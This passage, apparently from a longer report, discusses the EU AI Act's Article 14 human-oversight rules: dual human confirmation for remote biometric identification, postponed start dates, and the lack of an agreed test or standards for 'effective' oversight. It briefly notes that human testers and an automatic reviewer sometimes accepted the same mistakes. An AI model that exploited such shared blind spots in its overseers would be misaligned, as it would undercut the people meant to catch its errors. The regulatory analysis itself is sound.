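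Article 14 doesn't generally require approval for every action, so it conflicts with Anthropic's position less than one might expect. It comes closest to doing so for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses. The second person will catch fewer mistakes if both tend to accept the same ones, as the testers and the automatic reviewer sometimes did.

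These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives their new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so an agent that adds a PDF button to an invoicing website would probably fall outside it.

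Even for systems the Act covers, there is no agreed test of whether oversight is "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining clear standards for this as a continuing challenge. The official technical standards might have helped, because a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. But the standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one standard, on quality management. A stop button lets users intervene, but its presence is not evidence of how often they will notice that they should. Until there is an agreed test, a provider could at least report catch rates for its own users and the conditions under which it measured them.
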